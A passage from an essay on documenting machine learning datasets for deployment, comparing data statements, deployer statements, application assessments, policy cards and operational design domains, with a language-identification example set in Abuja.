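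But the hospital would need the accuracy for each group, which comes from disaggregated evaluation and belongs in a model card. A data statement describes who is in the test data, not how well the model did on them. If the test data contained only edited English, nobody would know the figure of 55%, but the data statement would at least show that it was missing. Without that figure, the accuracy could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95 in the Midwest and from 0.19 to 0.99 in Abuja, so its absence matters much more in Abuja.

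The formula assumes that only the mix changes. Rauh and colleagues use the term "portability trap", from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, for the mistake of moving a system to a new social context without understanding what else differs. In Abuja, at least three other things could differ.

Accuracy within a group may change. "Other varieties" might mean African American English in the Midwest and Nigerian English in Abuja, and the identifier might recognise only 40% of the Nigerian English. The expected accuracy would then be 0.51, not 0.63. Narrower groups reduce this problem, but each needs its own test data. The sepsis model's specificity also varied between hospitals, so even a carefully measured rate may not hold elsewhere.

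The meaning of a label may change too. Suppose many people in Abuja mix English and Hausa in one post. The original annotators may have labelled such posts "not English", while the hospital wants to keep them because its staff can read both languages. The identifier would then reject posts that the hospital needs, even though those rejections are correct by the annotators' standard.

Finally, the same error can lead to different actions. If DiseaseAlert sent rejected posts to a person instead of discarding them, the 3,700 errors would take about five hours to read at five seconds per post, and the hospital would lose no information. Accuracy would still be 0.63. The formula leaves out what happens after an error, so the application column needs the rows on decisions and other components.

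### More fields in the dataset's own document

The simplest way to document the application would be to add questions to the data statement. Curators already write it, and readers would need to find only one file. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) offers a precedent, proposing to add security questions to datasheets. It argues that only a few are necessary because the datasheet already covers outside access, sensitive data, preprocessing and maintenance.

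Security questions suit a datasheet because many of the answers are the same wherever people use the data. For example, whether a dataset contains confidential medical details doesn't depend on which hospital downloads it. The share of Nigerian English in posts from Abuja, however, describes the city rather than the dataset.

Data statements also have difficulty covering the application context because a dataset's makers cannot foresee all its uses. To cover them, the makers of BookCorpus would have had to describe organisations they had never heard of and keep the descriptions up to date.

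Defenders of this design could reply that a curator can state a dataset's limits without knowing its uses. "Contains no Nigerian English and no social media posts" would have been enough to alert the hospital. A field that prompts curators to write such a sentence is worth having, and Croissant's limitations field already does this. But somebody in Abuja would still have to recognise that the limitation matters there.

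Data statements have a deliberately narrow scope. When McMillan-Major and colleagues reviewed the drafts from their 2020 workshop, they looked for "overshoot", their term for background material that went beyond the dataset and belonged elsewhere. The current guide by McMillan-Major and Bender also tells writers not to blur the boundaries between elements. This caution makes sense, since a reader looking for the speakers' native languages should not have to search through speculation about possible products.

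### A matching statement by each deployer

Instead, each deployer could write its own statement, using the application column of the paired schema. The hospital would describe its setting in Abuja and the curator would describe the data, so neither would have to guess about what the other knows. Because the two documents would have the same headings in the same order, a reader could compare them row by row.

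Version 3 of the data statement would need little change to fit such a pair. Its header already lists the statement's authors separately from the dataset's curators, since they may be different people, and gives each document its own version number. A deployer's statement could name the exact version of the data statement it was compared with.

The work would mainly burden small organisations with little time, but they could share some of it. Surgeries in the same town serve similar callers, so a regional health body could write the entries on accents, languages and telephones once for all of them. Each surgery would then add entries on its own staff, transfer rules and bypass list.

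Holmes and colleagues suggest using language models to search policies, logs and job advertisements and to propose topics for discussion. They add that informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure can usually be discovered only by talking to the people involved. In South Yorkshire, most surgeries had never checked whether callers without a smartphone could reach a person, so there was probably no document about this for a language model to find.

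Disputed facts are harder to deal with. A hospital that describes its patients has to choose categories, and the choice can change the result. For example, some people consider Nigerian Pidgin a separate language and others a form of English. If 2,000 posts in a sample were in Pidgin, counting them as English would change both the shares in the formula and the number of errors. Staff may also hold mistaken or insulting ideas about how their patients speak.

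McMillan-Major and Bender recommend letting communities choose the categories and checking a draft for words that people might find diminishing. A deployer could do the same, and record both views where people disagree. Holmes and colleagues likewise want to include people whom the choice of criteria could disadvantage. But the deployer would still decide whom to invite, so the patients who complain most about the system might not be asked.

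Even two excellent statements could sit in separate folders. The schema makes the comparison easier, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for it.

### An application document that contains the data statement

The third design starts with the application and includes the data statement as one part. The early calls for algorithmic impact statements had this structure. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) similarly suggests a card that describes the effects of an AI use and draws on datasheets and model cards. A company developing recruitment software, for instance, could add categories for reducing bias and complying with discrimination law.

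The main advantage of the assessment is that someone has to compare the data with the place where the system will be used, and has to do so by a deadline. Whoever signs the assessment has descriptions of both and must explain why the data suit the place. If something goes wrong, other people can check that explanation.

The combined document could also help people challenge a decision. Bender and Friedman point out that American law entitles people to understand and contest a government decision that deprives them of liberty or property. They argue that this is impossible when the decision relies on an automated system and nobody can learn about its data. But a description of the data would rarely be enough. A student flagged for cheating by proctoring software would want to know whether the training videos included people with glasses, and also what the university did after the software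 flagged them.

But the deployer can include only what the supplier is willing to share. Bender and Friedman expected some groups to share a dataset but withhold demographic details, either to avoid bad publicity or to protect the people in the dataset. They recommended that even organisations such as the US National Security Agency write data statements for internal use, and that everyone else avoid systems without this information. A small surgery with only one or two suppliers to choose from would find it difficult to avoid such systems.

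Documentation can be partly confidential. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends generating two versions of a system card from the same records, one for internal use and one for the public. A deployer belongs to neither audience, since it is outside the supplier's organisation but may need details that the supplier would not publish, such as error rates for specific groups. A third version, covered by a confidentiality agreement, would provide those details. The supplier would still control what went into each version, so a contract would have to list the entries that the deployer required.

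An application document also has more parts that can go out of date. The supplier may retrain the model, the hospital may open a new clinic, and people may move to another social network. Linking to a numbered version of the data statement is safer than copying its text. McMillan-Major and Bender require a new version of the statement whenever the dataset changes version, so mismatched version numbers would at least show that the application document needs to be checked again.

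Mavračić (2025), of the company Symbiotic Dynamics, suggests stronger measures in *Policy Cards*. A policy card is a machine-readable file of rules for one deployed AI agent. It specifies what the agent may and may not do, and when it must ask a person. The file must name the application, its stakeholders and the legal jurisdiction, and it can include an expiry date. It also links to other documentation, such as model cards and data cards.

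One section of the card sets performance thresholds, at least one of which must mark a critical failure. The hospital could have the software raise an alarm whenever the language identifier rejected more than a certain share of posts. With the invented figures, it rejected 7% of English posts in the Midwest and 37% in Abuja, so an alarm could have gone off on the first day. Choosing the threshold would require local knowledge, because many posts in a multilingual city really aren't in English.

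The accompanying validator checks that required fields are present and that the card does not expire before it takes effect. It cannot check whether the list of affected people is complete. A policy card could therefore keep a good description of the hospital from becoming outdated unnoticed, but somebody would still have to write that description.

Adding fields to the data statement takes the least work of the three designs but gives a deployer little information about its own setting. A matching statement seems to be enough for tools whose errors are easy to notice and correct. The case for a full application document is stronger in a hospital or a university, where errors can do serious harm, and the matching statement could be one chapter of that document. In each case, the data statement can stay almost as it is.

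### Setting the operating conditions first

Engineers of automated vehicles start with the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. From these they derive what the training and test data must contain, and then check the data against that list. With data statements the order is usually reversed, because the dataset exists before a deployer asks whether it suits a particular place.

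*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by Markus Borg and colleagues, shows how this works in a complete safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK is an experimental emergency brake that recognises pedestrians and runs in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues restricted it to rural roads in clear daytime weather, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They then set requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For example, night-time images would be irrelevant, and a set in which every pedestrian was close to the car would be incomplete.

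The team also added a check that runs while the system is in use. If a camera image is too unlike the training data, SMIRK does not act on its detection. This gives some protection when real conditions differ from the documented ones.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning follows a similar order. Applicants first define the operating conditions for the whole system and for its machine learning component, and then have to show that the data are complete and representative for those conditions.

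If the hospital in Abuja had worked this way, it would first have specified that the system must handle informal posts in Nigerian English. The identifier's training data would then have failed the completeness test before anyone installed the software. The paired schema could supply the headings for such a specification, with the application column filled in first.

The comparison with driving has limits. Borg and colleagues used simulated images, so they could generate any that were missing, while a hospital cannot produce thousands of authentic posts on demand. Road type and speed are also easier to measure than a caller's accent or how well a patient copes with technology.

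Restricting the domain has different consequences when it excludes people. A carmaker can reasonably decide that its system will not drive in snow, but a surgery cannot exclude patients with Yorkshire accents from its system unless it gives them an equally good way to get through. The proctoring company's rule that students must be alone in the room had the same flaw. A specification of this kind should therefore record what happens to everyone it leaves out.

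### Turning documentation into requirements

A deployer that has specified its conditions still has to find out whether an existing dataset or model meets them. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, Heyn and Horkoff, 2025) examines how much of the necessary information is already in model cards and datasheets. In software engineering, a requirement is a statement of what a system must do or which conditions it must satisfy, precise enough to check later.

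The study covered more than 1,200 sentences from ten model cards and ten datasheets for different fields, including medical imaging, translation and product reviews. A sentence counted as relevant if it covered matters such as the intended use, performance, limits or operating conditions. On average, 83% of the sentences in the model cards and 88% of those in the datasheets were relevant.

These shares are probably higher than usual, because Peng and colleagues deliberately looked for good examples in papers that cited the original proposals, and they defined relevance broadly. The shares also count only the sentences that are present, so a card with ten sentences, all relevant, would score 100% even if it omitted everything about the people in the data.

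The team then rewrote the relevant sentences using three established formats for requirements.

| Format | How it works | Relevant information captured, by document |
|---|---|---|
| EARS | Short sentence patterns built around "shall" | 37–79% |
| Rupp's template | Sentence patterns that also allow "should" and "may" | 41–80% |
| Volere | A form with fields for reasons, risks, dependencies and open issues | All of it, but 26–77% as background facts, not requirements |

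Deployers often most need the information that the first two formats handled badly. The model card for Llama 2, a language model from Meta, states that the developers tested it only in English. Rewriting this as "the model shall be tested in multiple languages" would replace the limitation with a commitment the developers never made. The documentation for an image dataset describes it as "believed to be more representative". EARS has no way to express that doubt, so an EARS version would state the belief as fact.

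Volere keeps such statements as background, which preserves their meaning, but it has no categories specific to machine learning. Rules about where the training data come from and how to measure performance both end up under "solution constraint", so a reader looking for the origin of the data would have to open every entry under that heading.

Deriving requirements from documents about a finished product is also risky, because the product may already meet them. If a developer writes that a model accepts images of a certain size, the derived requirement is "the model shall accept images of that size". A list of such requirements could make any product look perfectly suited to its task. Peng and colleagues mainly want to help engineers fit existing components into larger systems, and such a list is useful for that, but a deployer has to write its own requirements before reading the supplier's.

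The application column of the paired schema might include the hospital's requirement that the identifier recognise at least 90% of English posts from Abuja. The entry "Trained only on highly edited American and British English" in the data statement would be evidence that the identifier was unlikely to meet this requirement. The hospital could then ask for a test on local posts before buying the system.
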